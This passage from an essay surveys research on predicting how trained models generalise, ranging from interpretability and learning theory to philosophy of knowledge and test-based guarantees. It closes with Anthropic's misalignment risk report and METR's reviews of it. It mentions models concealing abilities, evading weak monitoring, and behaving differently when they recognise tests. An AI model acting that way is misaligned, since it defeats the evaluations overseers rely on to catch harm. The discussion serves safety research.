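Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) give causes a larger role in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*. They worked mainly with Llama-3-8B, a Meta language model with 8 billion weights, and predicted, without consulting the right answer, whether the model's answer to a question was correct.

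In one of their tasks, the model must say whether an item's price lies between two bounds. A sensible method is to compare the price with each bound and combine the results. To test whether the model works this way, the researchers run it on two questions and copy a small part of its internal activity from one run into the other. When the answer changes as it would if that part stored the result of a comparison, they have located a *causal variable*.

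They can then examine a new question, such as one with prices in lira instead of dollars. Their best method, *counterfactual simulation*, copies the variable's value from the new question into several runs on familiar questions that the model answers correctly. If these runs now produce the answer the model gave to the new question, that answer probably came from the comparison rather than from an incidental feature of the prompt.

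The table gives AUROCs for telling correct answers from incorrect ones. In the second task, the model reads about two people, one of whom gives something away, and has to name the recipient.

| Basis for the prediction | Prices in dollars | Prices in lira | Familiar names | Names from another language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model's confidence in its answer | 0.793 | 0.631 | 0.935 | 0.767 |
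| A probe at the end of the prompt | 0.955 | 0.627 | 0.822 | 0.607 |
| Counterfactual simulation | 0.907 | 0.856 | 0.999 | 0.997 |

The probe was the best predictor for prices in dollars but did little better than guessing for prices in lira. Counterfactual simulation's predictions worsened much less, and they were the best in eight of ten tests with altered inputs. Its advantage was smaller on an exam covering 57 subjects, where the researchers knew almost nothing about the model's method beyond the multiple-choice format. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that someone usually has to propose the method before anyone can search for it.

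They also found variables in early layers that strongly affected the answer but poorly predicted whether it was right, probably because the model computed them correctly even when it later went wrong. A variable's causal role therefore doesn't guarantee that it is useful for prediction. Li and colleagues' sign-matching heads show that a feature can also predict a rule without supporting it.

Li and colleagues predict a model's rule before anyone has an input that separates the candidate rules, whereas Huang and colleagues need the new input, though not its label, and check whether the model still uses its usual method. This check can't reveal a mistake if the usual method implements a concept other than the intended one. For example, a model that counts brackets in "(())" also counts them in ")(", so a simulation based on its counting mechanism would predict a correct answer for both, even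 though the model gets the second wrong.

### From data to structure to behaviour

Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues argue that assuring a model's safety requires understanding how training data shape its internal structure and how that structure determines its behaviour on new inputs. Most alignment methods, including fine-tuning and training on human feedback, change what the model learns from and so affect its structure only indirectly.

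They also argue that training could produce an unintended solution even if the data weren't underspecified. Suppose the intended solution fits the data best, but a simpler solution fits them almost as well. Their argument uses *singular learning theory*, which the mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed to describe Bayesian learning in models such as neural networks. Let $u$ be the simple solution and $v$ the intended one, with average losses $\ell(u)$ and $\ell(v)$. Their complexities $\lambda(u)$ and $\lambda(v)$ are lower the more freely the weights can vary without much increase in loss. After $n$ examples, the log-odds of $u$ against $v$ are roughly:

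$\log\frac{p(u)}{p(v)} \approx n\,[\ell(v) - \ell(u)] + [\lambda(v) - \lambda(u)]\log n$

The simple solution's penalty for extra loss grows in proportion to the number of examples, $n$, while its advantage from lower complexity grows only in proportion to $\log n$. The intended solution therefore becomes more probable with enough data, but it may need a lot. If the simple solution's loss is higher by 0.001 and its complexity lower by 10, it remains more probable until the learner has seen about 117,000 examples.

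The formula describes an ideal Bayesian learner, and ordinary training may not behave like one. But Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues cite an experiment in which small transformers did first approach a simpler solution and then move to a more complex one.

They use the history of steam engines to argue that trial and error won't be enough. Engineers built the early engines without a theory of heat, but accidents at higher pressures made thermodynamics necessary. They answer the objection that nobody will ever understand large networks well enough by noting that researchers have already found a good deal of interpretable structure in language models, but concede that it may be impossible to understand them as well as safety requires.

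Their argument gives good reason to doubt that passing tests is sufficient, but it doesn't establish that only a theory of internal structure can supply the missing evidence. In the bracket task, a few strings on which the candidate rules give different answers would identify the model's rule faster and more reliably than analysing its attention. The case for studying internal structure is stronger for systems where nobody can list or label such inputs.

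They also hope developers will learn to choose data that produce a desired structure, an approach they call *patterning*. Wang and Murfet tried this on the bracket task. They estimated how giving more weight to each training string would change the complexity of the nesting and counting solutions. They then added more of the most influential kinds of string to the training data, using only strings on which the two rules agree. They trained 100 models on each version of the data.

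| Training data | Separating strings rejected, on average |
|---|---|
| Original | 31% |
| More strings that would nest but for two extra closing brackets at the end | 0.4% |
| More strings that narrowly miss having equal numbers | 50% |

Familiar strings alone therefore changed which rule the models learned. The theory was only partly right about why, because Wang and Murfet designed the last set to make counting more complex, but it made nesting simpler instead. To find the influential strings, they also had to know already how 30 models behaved on separating strings.

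### Evidence from larger models

To establish that hierarchical heads accompany nesting, Li and colleagues also needed many comparable models and strings on which the candidate rules give different answers. The developer of a large language model usually has one final model and no list of the rules it might have learned. Li and colleagues add that a single head is likely to matter less in a larger network.

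An interpretation of a model's internals can also be underspecified. In *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) imagine a translation model trained on data in which all the doctors are men and all the men are doctors. One of its units is active whenever the model chooses a masculine word in Spanish. The unit might represent "doctor", which would suggest bias, or "male", which would not, and sentences like those in the training data can't show which. Lee and colleagues conclude that researchers should state interpretations in a form that new inputs could refute. *Position* (2026) warns that checking an explanation only on the data that produced it can create an illusion of understanding. Some popular methods give plausible explanations of networks with random weights.

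*Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026), which presents research from 2024 on Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet, expresses the hope that interpretability could serve as a "test set for safety". Its tool for finding concepts in the model's activity was trained only on text but also worked on images. This result is encouraging, but the paper calls it very preliminary.

Other work has started to connect internals with later behaviour in more realistic settings. Yang and Park (2026), in *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, trained 278 small transformers on statements about 5,175 cities, such as the distance between two of them. They fine-tuned each model to calculate angles between cities in the same part of the world and tested it on combinations from different parts. The models had similar losses before fine-tuning, but their best accuracy on the new combinations ranged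 from 7% to 50%.

To find the cause, Yang and Park copied the internal map of the cities from a successful model into two unsuccessful ones, which raised their accuracy to 27% and 28%. Training the unsuccessful models to imitate the successful model's outputs left them at about 7%. Copying representations had a similar benefit in two language models with 160 million and 410 million weights. But probing the map in advance only weakly predicted which models would succeed. The 10% of models that the probe ranked highest included 7 of the 15 most successful, along with about 20 others that did worse.

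In *Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It*, Mehri and Schütze (2026) made better forecasts without needing a population of retrained models, because they compared different facts within each model. They took relations a language model already knew, such as which continent a city is in, and replaced each answer with an arbitrary label, such as an animal. After fine-tuning the model on some of the cities, they tested whether it gave the right animal for the rest. The more easily a simple probe could read the original relation from the model before fine-tuning, the better the model did. Across 70 relations, this correlation was between 0.87 and 0.92 in each of eleven language models.

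In *Diagnosing Generalization Failures from Representational Geometry Markers*, Chou, Kirsanov and colleagues (2026) measured how image classifiers arrange familiar images internally. They applied the measure to 20 publicly available network designs, each with an older and a newer set of weights. The newer weights were more accurate on familiar classes. But in designs where the older weights represented each class in a richer, less compressed way, the older weights did better when the researchers reused the network for new classes. For those designs, a developer who chose weights by held-out accuracy would have picked the set that did worse on new classes.

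Banerjee, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2026), in *Can Circuit Alignment Predict OOD Generalization?*, scored 48 image classifiers by whether they use the same circuits for the same class across different styles of picture. The scores had a rank correlation of 0.88 with accuracy on an unfamiliar style, compared with 0.58 for the best of three measures that compare activations. Both studies of image classifiers predict how well a network will do overall, which helps in choosing between networks but doesn't identify the concept any of them has learned.

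It is still difficult to predict how strengthening one trait in a language model will change its other traits. Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*, strengthened one trait at a time in models with up to 120 billion weights and measured the effect on 23 others. Training for cooperation, for example, made the models comply more often with harmful requests. The best forecasts came from doing the same fine-tuning on other models, with a rank correlation of 0.71. Predictions by Claude Opus 5.5 reached about 0.35. These forecasts relied on behaviour and general knowledge, and Hunter and colleagues didn't test whether using a model's internals would give better ones.

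The *AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (Štefánik, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026) is a contest to detect lucky answers. Entrants receive a model's correct answer to an olympiad mathematics problem and predict whether the model would still be right after changes to the problem, such as different side lengths for a triangle. They may use the model's internal activity. Before the contest opened, the organisers tried two simple methods on a model with 8 billion weights. A probe was right 58% of the time, and a classifier based on the model's confidence as it reasoned was right 69% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

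## Lucky training runs and what a developer can know

A model that would still be right if the problem changed isn't guessing. But it may be lucky in another way, because the same training with a different random seed might have produced a model that gets the problem wrong.

Suppose a developer trains 100 bracket classifiers that differ only in their seeds, and all of them get a perfect held-out score. Suppose also that 60 learn the nesting rule, 30 learn the counting rule, and ten accept any unfamiliar string that begins with an opening bracket, like the third cluster in Li and colleagues' experiment. The developer picks a model at random, without knowing which rule it follows, and it happens to be a nesting model. A user then gives it the string "())(", and it correctly rejects it. The other 40 models would have accepted the string, so one might say that the correct answer was luck.

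### Luck that doesn't prevent knowledge

Some kinds of luck don't prevent knowledge. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Luck* credits the American philosopher Peter Unger with identifying three of them in 1968. First, the fact itself may be an accident. A car crash is an accident, but a witness can still know that it happened. Second, a person may be lucky to exist. The only survivor of a plane crash is lucky to be alive, but she can know that she survived. Third, a person may be lucky to have the abilities that knowledge requires. In the encyclopedia's example, a bullet enters someone's head and narrowly misses every part of the brain needed for thought. She is extremely lucky to be able to know anything, but she can still know that someone shot her.

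The nesting model's luck is of this last kind. Its training seed produced an ability that 40 of the 100 seeds didn't. Now that the model has this ability, its rejection of "())(" doesn't depend on further luck.

In 1992 the philosopher Mylan Engel drew a related distinction between *evidential luck* and *veritic luck*. People are evidentially lucky if they have their evidence by luck but, given that evidence, it is no accident that their belief is true. They are veritically lucky if, given their evidence, their belief is true only by luck. Suppose a bank robber's mask slips for a moment and the teller sees that the robber is the president of the bank. The teller was lucky to see his face, but she knows who he is. Engel argued that only veritic luck is incompatible with knowledge, and that every real Gettier case involves it. In his paper *Epistemic Luck*, Pritchard also holds that several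 kinds of luck are compatible with knowledge.

Hamid Vahid disputes that luck in one's evidence is harmless. He proposed in 2001 that people lack knowledge if they could easily have been unjustified in believing the same thing. On this view, luck in training might matter, because the model could easily have ended up with a bad basis for the same answer. But the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that Vahid's condition gives the wrong result for the bank teller. She knows, even though she could easily have kept her eyes on the cash drawer, in which case she would have had no good reason to suspect the president.

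Pritchard's own 2003 definition of veritic luck uses possible worlds instead of evidence. A true belief is veritically lucky if it is false in nearly all the nearby worlds where the person forms it in the same way. If "the same way" means asking this particular model, the user's belief that "())(" doesn't nest is not lucky at all. If it means running the training procedure and asking whatever model comes out, the user gets a wrong answer in 40% of runs. That is too much error for the belief to meet the safety condition, but 40% is far from "nearly all", so the belief still isn't veritically lucky by this definition. It would be if, say, only three runs in 100 had learned the nesting rule.

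No theory of knowledge that allows fallible evidence can remove luck altogether. The encyclopedia's example is someone whose experiences are exactly like ours but come from a deceiving demon. None of that person's beliefs about the world are safe. We are lucky not to be in the same position, even if it is no accident that our safe beliefs are true. Similarly, the developer was lucky to get the nesting model, even though that model's correct answers don't depend on luck.

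### This model or this training procedure

The two readings of "the same way" are an instance of the generality problem. Earl Conee and Richard Feldman gave the best-known statement of it in their 1998 paper *The Generality Problem for Reliabilism*. In their example, Smith looks out of a window on a sunny afternoon and comes to believe there is a maple tree near the house. This event belongs to many types, such as seeing something, identifying a tree by its leaves, and forming a belief indoors. Each type produces true beliefs at its own rate, so a reliabilist has to specify which type matters. Conee and Feldman argued that reliabilists had no principled way to do this.

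The process type can't be too narrow or too broad. If it includes only this one event, the process is 100% reliable when the belief is true and 0% reliable when it is false. If it is as broad as "seeing something", a clear view in daylight and a glimpse at dusk count as equally reliable. The safety condition has the same problem.

In the bracket case, two accurate descriptions of what the user did give different error rates on strings like "())(", one zero and the other 40%. One could argue for the narrower description because training ended long before the user typed the string. Bogardus would say that the danger had passed, though Grundmann, as we saw, doesn't think that matters.

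In practice, the right description depends on what the person relying on the method will keep fixed. A user who will send a million strings to the same saved copy of the model wants to know how often that copy makes mistakes, and the seeds that the developer didn't use don't affect that. A hospital that trains its own diagnostic model by following another hospital's published directions is relying on the procedure, so it should ask about the other runs. A company that retrains its model every month is also relying on the procedure, even if this month's model is good.

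This doesn't solve the generality problem for knowledge in general, since people like Smith aren't planning to rerun anything. Juan Comesaña, who devised the Halloween party case, proposed in 2006 that the relevant type of process is forming a belief with a particular content on particular evidence. In the developer's case, the belief is that her model nests, and the evidence is its perfect held-out score. Someone who formed that belief on that evidence for each of her 100 runs would be right 60 times.

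### What the developer doesn't know

The model is reliable, but its developer doesn't know this. She correctly believes that it nests, but she would have seen the same score and formed the same belief with any of the other 40 models. By Engel's definition she is veritically lucky, because given her evidence it is just luck that her belief is true.

A higher success rate would make her belief more likely to be true, but the difficulty would remain. If 99 of the 100 runs had learned to nest, she would resemble Lottie, who concludes from the odds alone that her ticket has lost. A single well-chosen test could give her knowledge, as the newspaper does for Lottie. Suppose she enters "())(" by accident and sees the model reject it. She is lucky to have this evidence, as the teller was lucky to see the robber's face. But both of the other rules accept the string, so if they are the only alternatives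 and the model follows its rule consistently, she now knows that it nests.

What the user knows is harder to say. The user relies on the nesting model, whose answers are safe, but has never heard about the other 40 runs. Some philosophers hold that a person lacks knowledge if there is a *defeater*, a true statement that would destroy their justification if they learned it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents two cases that pull in different directions:

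- A teacher sees Tom Grabit, a student she knows well, steal a library book. Unknown to her, Tom's mother has said that Tom was thousands of miles away and that his identical twin was in the library. Hearing this would shake the teacher's confidence. But the mother is delusional and there is no twin, so it seems that the teacher knows who took the book.
- John clearly remembers locking his front door this morning, and the door is locked. Unknown to him, his wife came home, unlocked it and, unusually for her, locked it again when she left. John doesn't seem to know that the door is locked.

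In both cases the person would lose their justification if they learned the missing fact, and philosophers who use defeaters disagree about how to separate the two cases. They seem to differ in that the teacher really did see Tom, while John's memory has nothing to do with why the door is locked now. For the user of the nesting model, the other 40 runs are more like the mother's story, because learning about them would shake the user's confidence but they are misleading about this model, which does check the nesting. The developer is more like John, because her evidence is a score that the model would have got whether or not it had learned to nest.

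Once the user hears about the 40 runs, however, it would be unreasonable to keep treating the model's answers as settled before someone has tested it on separating inputs. The model hasn't changed, and its answers are as safe as before, but the user now has a reason for doubt that only more evidence can remove.

### Beliefs that natural selection produced

Moral philosophers have argued for two decades about a similar discovery, concerning the origin of human values. *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment* (Dale and Saad, 2024) introduces it with a thought experiment inspired by the philosopher Richard Joyce. You believe that baobab trees are native to Australia, and then you find out that someone gave you a pill designed to make you believe this. Your belief may still be true, perhaps by coincidence, but you no longer have any justification for it, because the pill would have produced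 it whether or not it was true. Information that removes your justification for a belief without showing that the belief is false is called an *undercutting defeater*.

An *evolutionary debunking argument* treats natural selection as the pill. It claims that selection significantly shaped some or all of our values and that selection doesn't track moral truth, and it concludes that the values selection shaped are unjustified. Joyce argues that our moral sense evolved because it helped people cooperate, so we can explain why people have moral beliefs without supposing that any of them are true. Sharon Street argued in 2006 that we have no reason to think knowing moral truths would have helped our ancestors reproduce. If that's right, and moral truths don't depend on what anyone thinks, selection could have given us the right values only by a remarkable coincidence.

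David Enoch, who defends such truths, has replied that the match needn't be a coincidence. If survival is at least somewhat good, then selection for moral beliefs that help people survive also pushes people towards beliefs that are roughly true. Critics object that "survival is good" is itself a moral belief, and the argument was supposed to put all moral beliefs in doubt. Street's own solution is *constructivism*, the view that moral facts depend on people's attitudes. As Dale and Saad point out, no one worries that evolution has misled us about etiquette, because our attitudes settle what counts as good manners.

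One could make the same argument about a trained model. If the model answers separating inputs correctly even though its training score didn't depend on them, its correct answers would seem to be a coincidence.

This fairly describes the developer's position when she knows only the held-out score. But training differs in two ways from evolution as Street describes it. The labels in the bracket data come from the intended rule, so training tracks the truth on familiar strings, whereas selection on Street's account never tracked moral truth. The developer can also check the model independently, using strings whose correct answers she already knows. A moral philosopher has no equivalent check, because any judgement used to check our values is one of the judgements in question.

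A model's match with the intended rule on separating inputs may also have an explanation, as Enoch thinks the match between our moral beliefs and moral truths does. For example, most of Qin and colleagues' models learned the intended rule for questions because the statements they had practised repeating favoured that rule, so their success was not a coincidence. The comparison with evolution becomes closer when nobody can label the separating inputs, as when code has bugs too subtle for the engineer to spot.

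Dale and Saad apply debunking arguments to the problem of choosing values for AI systems. In one of their cases, an engineer has entirely correct values, but her evidence misleadingly suggests that a sweeping debunking argument is sound and that all human values are therefore deeply and irreparably mistaken. She notices that the argument applies to her own values. Dale and Saad think it intuitively wrong to say that she should still give those values to her AI system. Her values are right, but as things stand she isn't entitled to rely on them. Similarly, a developer who has the right model but has just learned about the other 40 runs isn't entitled to rely on that model as things stand, although the developer's evidence, unlike the engineer's, is accurate.

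The engineer can't fall back on a rule such as "follow the true moral theory, whatever it is", because choosing that rule would also depend on a moral judgement. She has more options if an argument casts doubt on only some values, such as a taste for retribution or a bias in favour of one's own species. She can then correct those values or use the system only where they are irrelevant. The size of the suspected error also matters, because values that are only roughly right may still lead to tolerable outcomes. Dale and Saad stress that it is extremely controversial whether these arguments are sound, but add that even unsound ones matter, partly because an AI system might accept one and change its values in response.

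### Updating on five passed tests

Unlike the engineer, the developer of the bracket classifier can gather more evidence. Suppose she knows from earlier experiments how often each rule turns up, and starts with a probability of 0.6 for the nesting rule, 0.3 for the counting rule and 0.1 for the first-bracket rule. She draws test strings at random from those that a nesting model rejects and a counting model accepts. A first-bracket model rejects those that begin with a closing bracket, which make up 55% of such strings at a length of 20, rounded here to half for simplicity.

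If the model rejects five strings in a row, Bayes' theorem gives the probability of the nesting rule as:

$\frac{0.6 \times 1}{0.6 \times 1 + 0.3 \times 0 + 0.1 \times (1/2)^5} = \frac{0.6}{0.603} \approx 0.995$

| Tests passed | Nesting | Counting | First bracket |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.600 | 0.300 | 0.100 |
| 1 | 0.923 | 0 | 0.077 |
| 2 | 0.960 | 0 | 0.040 |
| 5 | 0.995 | 0 | 0.005 |

The first test is the most useful because it eliminates the counting rule. The remaining tests are meant to detect a model that is right half the time.

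The tests also become part of the user's method if the developer releases only models that pass five of them. About 0.5% of the models that pass will follow the first-bracket rule, so a released model has about a 0.5% chance of accepting "())(", instead of 40%. The generality problem is then much less pressing, because the answer looks reliable whether the method is described as using this model or as using whatever model passes the tests.

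The figure of 0.995 depends on how the developer picks the strings. If she writes them by hand and always starts with a closing bracket, because that is the most obvious way to break the nesting, a first-bracket model passes every time. The probability that the model follows the nesting rule then can't rise above 0.6/0.7, or about 0.857, however many strings she tries.

It also depends on her list of rules. Suppose she should have reserved 2% for a rule she hasn't thought of, which passes all her tests but fails on some other kind of input, and reduced the other three probabilities in proportion. Five passes then raise the nesting rule's probability to only about 0.962, and more tests of the same kind can't raise it above 0.967. The unlisted rule's probability rises from 2% to 3.3%, because the tests have eliminated some of its competitors. By Goodman's argument, there are always rules like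 this, so the figure of 0.995 is right only if they are too improbable to matter.

### What a run of passed tests guarantees

There is a way to draw a conclusion from passed tests without any list of rules. Suppose a model fails a fraction $p$ of all the inputs a test could draw. It passes $n$ independent random tests with probability $(1-p)^n$. If it has passed all $n$, one can ask how large $p$ would have to be for this to be a surprising result. Setting the probability at 5% gives:

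$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \quad\text{so}\quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$

The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and it is accurate when $n$ is large. After 300 tests without a failure, the developer can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1%. After five tests without a failure, the exact upper limit on the failure rate is 45% at the same confidence level.

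Five passed tests were enough for near certainty in the Bayesian calculation, but they give much less assurance under the $3/n$ bound. This is because the bound allows any failure rate, while the Bayesian calculation allowed only zero, a half and one. It left out, for example, a model that fails 10% of the time, which has a 59% chance of passing five tests. Most of the developer's confidence after five tests therefore comes from what she believed about training before she ran them.

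A 95% confidence level means that a model with a failure rate above the limit would rarely pass, not that a model that passes is 95% likely to be good. Suppose only one run in 100 learns the intended rule, and the other 99 produce models that fail 45% of the tests. About five of those 99 will pass five tests in a row by chance, so only about one in six of the models that pass has learned the rule. A developer who trains many models and keeps whichever one passes has the same problem, so she needs to test the chosen model again on new inputs.

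### Sampling requirements as well as examples

The $3/n$ bound covers only the kind of input that the developer samples, but she may care about many kinds, each with its own standard for success. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2026), in *Alignment via Generalization*, give the example of a car that learns by imitating human drivers. On a wide road, drivers differ harmlessly in how far left or right they keep, and a model can improve its average score by predicting these differences better. Suppose model A does this better than model B but responds worse to rare hazards. Because hazards are so rare, A may have the better average score and still be catastrophically worse at driving. Imitation also teaches bad habits, such as rolling through stop signs.

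Practitioners therefore write separate requirements for stop signs, hazards and so on. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua ask whether a model that meets the requirements used in training will also meet others the developer would have wanted but didn't include. They call their framework *Aligned-PAC*, after "probably approximately correct" learning, the standard theory of how many examples a learner needs.

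In this framework a requirement $t$ consists of a loss function $\ell_t$, a distribution of inputs $\mathcal{D}_t$ and a threshold $\tau_t$ for the highest acceptable average loss. An ordinary held-out test corresponds to having just one requirement. Here there is a whole distribution $\mathcal{T}$ of requirements, and the aim is to find a model $f$ with a low probability of violating one drawn at random:

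$\Pr_{t \sim \mathcal{T}}\left[r_t(f) > \tau_t\right], \quad\text{where}\quad r_t(f) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathcal{D}_t}[\ell_t(f, x)]$

A model gets no extra credit for exceeding a threshold, so excellent driving on wide roads can't make up for hitting a pedestrian. The developer can also make hazards a large share of $\mathcal{T}$, however rare they are on the road.

Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua use the *misalignment gap* to measure how well success carries over to new requirements. For each requirement, they square the amount by which the model exceeds the threshold, or count zero if the model is within it. The gap is the average of these values over all requirements in $\mathcal{T}$ minus their average over the training requirements. A large gap means that the model's training results were misleading. A small gap is reassuring only if the model did well in training, since a model that fails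 everywhere can have a small gap too.

Their simplest method for estimating the gap draws $N$ fresh requirements and tests the model on $k$ new examples of each. It then draws $N$ times from the training requirements and does the same. With all losses between 0 and 1, the estimate is within $\varepsilon$ of the true gap with probability at least $1 - \delta$ if:

$N = \left\lceil \frac{8 \ln(4/\delta)}{\varepsilon^2} \right\rceil, \qquad k = \left\lceil \frac{1}{\varepsilon} \right\rceil$

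The half-brackets mean "round up". For an error of 0.1 and 95% confidence, this comes to 3,506 fresh requirements with ten examples each. Including the draws from the training requirements, the developer needs 70,120 examples.

Even this is less informative than it may seem, because the error applies to squared amounts. Suppose a model satisfies every training requirement but exceeds the threshold on every new one by 0.3, for instance by making mistakes 35% of the time when 5% is acceptable. Its gap is 0.3 squared, or 0.09, so an estimate with an error of 0.1 could come out at zero. To reduce the error to 0.01, the simple method needs about 350,000 fresh requirements and 70 million examples. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua describe a more efficient method that assesses most requirements roughly and only a few in detail. It needs far fewer examples, but they prove that no method can in general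 avoid needing a number of requirements that grows with $1/\varepsilon^2$.

A developer who only wants a pass or a fail needs far less data. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua also analyse a test that the model passes only if its average loss is within the threshold on every requirement drawn. At 95% confidence, a model that passes with 60 requirements and 35 examples of each (2,100 in total) exceeds the threshold by more than 0.1 on at most 10% of all requirements. The reasoning is the same as for the $3/n$ bound, but the limit is about $6/n$ because 35 examples may catch a bad violation only half the time. The test is strict, and a model that is exactly at the threshold on some requirements may well fail through bad luck.

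As with the simpler bound, the developer must choose the model before drawing the test requirements, and the guarantee doesn't give the probability that a model that passes is good. The framework also doesn't yet explain how many requirements a developer should train on. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua provide a training method that, under strong assumptions, satisfies all the training requirements, but they leave open when success on those requirements carries over to the rest.

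These guarantees all assume that $\mathcal{T}$ represents what the developer intends. If she generates 3,506 requirements that are all slight variations on stopping at stop signs, the calculations still hold, but for a distribution that leaves out most of driving. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua suggest that an AI agent could propose requirements and look for missing ones, but warn that it might have the same blind spots as the model being trained. A similar problem arises with the engineer who misses subtle bugs. If the loss functions for all the coding requirements use the engineer's verdicts, an evaluation simulator will satisfy every requirement the developer draws, however many she draws. The guarantees also assume that the model behaves the same way in tests as in use, which may not be true of a model that recognises tests.

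Aligned-PAC therefore extends what a test can show, but it still relies on the developer's judgement. With a held-out test, she has to assume that future inputs will resemble the sampled ones, while with Aligned-PAC she has to assume that the requirements she cares about resemble the sampled requirements. The second assumption may be easier to defend, because people can read a list of requirements and say what is missing.

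### Agreeing with a conclusion but not with its grounds

Developers of the most capable models have to defend assumptions like these in public. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that its models posed a low risk of causing a catastrophe through misalignment, meaning goals or behaviour that the company didn't intend. It claims, among other things, that the models are unlikely to have strong abilities they conceal, and that severe misalignment that is present everywhere but unnoticed is very unlikely. It supports the claim about unnoticed misalignment with four kinds of evidence: experience with earlier models, experience with adversarially designed training processes, an examination of how the company trained the models in question, and an assessment of the models themselves. The first three mostly concern training procedures, and the last concerns particular models.

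METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed this part of the report in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed as a best guess that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training had worked. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version also led them to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

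Jurkovic and colleagues were also not confident that the report's methods would have detected a higher risk. Anthropic's conclusion may therefore fail Nozick's sensitivity condition, because Anthropic might have reached it by the same methods even if it had been false. The developer with the perfect held-out score is in the same position, since her belief about her model is true but she would have believed the same of the other 40.

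The review also has limits. The reviewers describe it as relatively lightweight and based it only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto publication or redact any part of the review, though it made no redactions, and the reviewers say they changed none of their conclusions in response to its comments.

METR has reached similarly mixed conclusions about another part of Anthropic's case, which concerns AI systems that automate research. In its February report, Anthropic argued that the catastrophic risk from such automation was very low. METR (2026) published a review in May and found that the report did not adequately support this conclusion. For the August report, Anthropic gave the reviewers extensive non-public data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, METR agreed that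 catastrophic risks from the models of mid-July were low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

Even if everyone agrees that the risk of misalignment was low, the reasons for that conclusion matter for later models. If the risk was low mainly because the July models couldn't do enough damage, that reason will weaken as their successors become more capable, and Anthropic will need better evidence about what those successors have learned.
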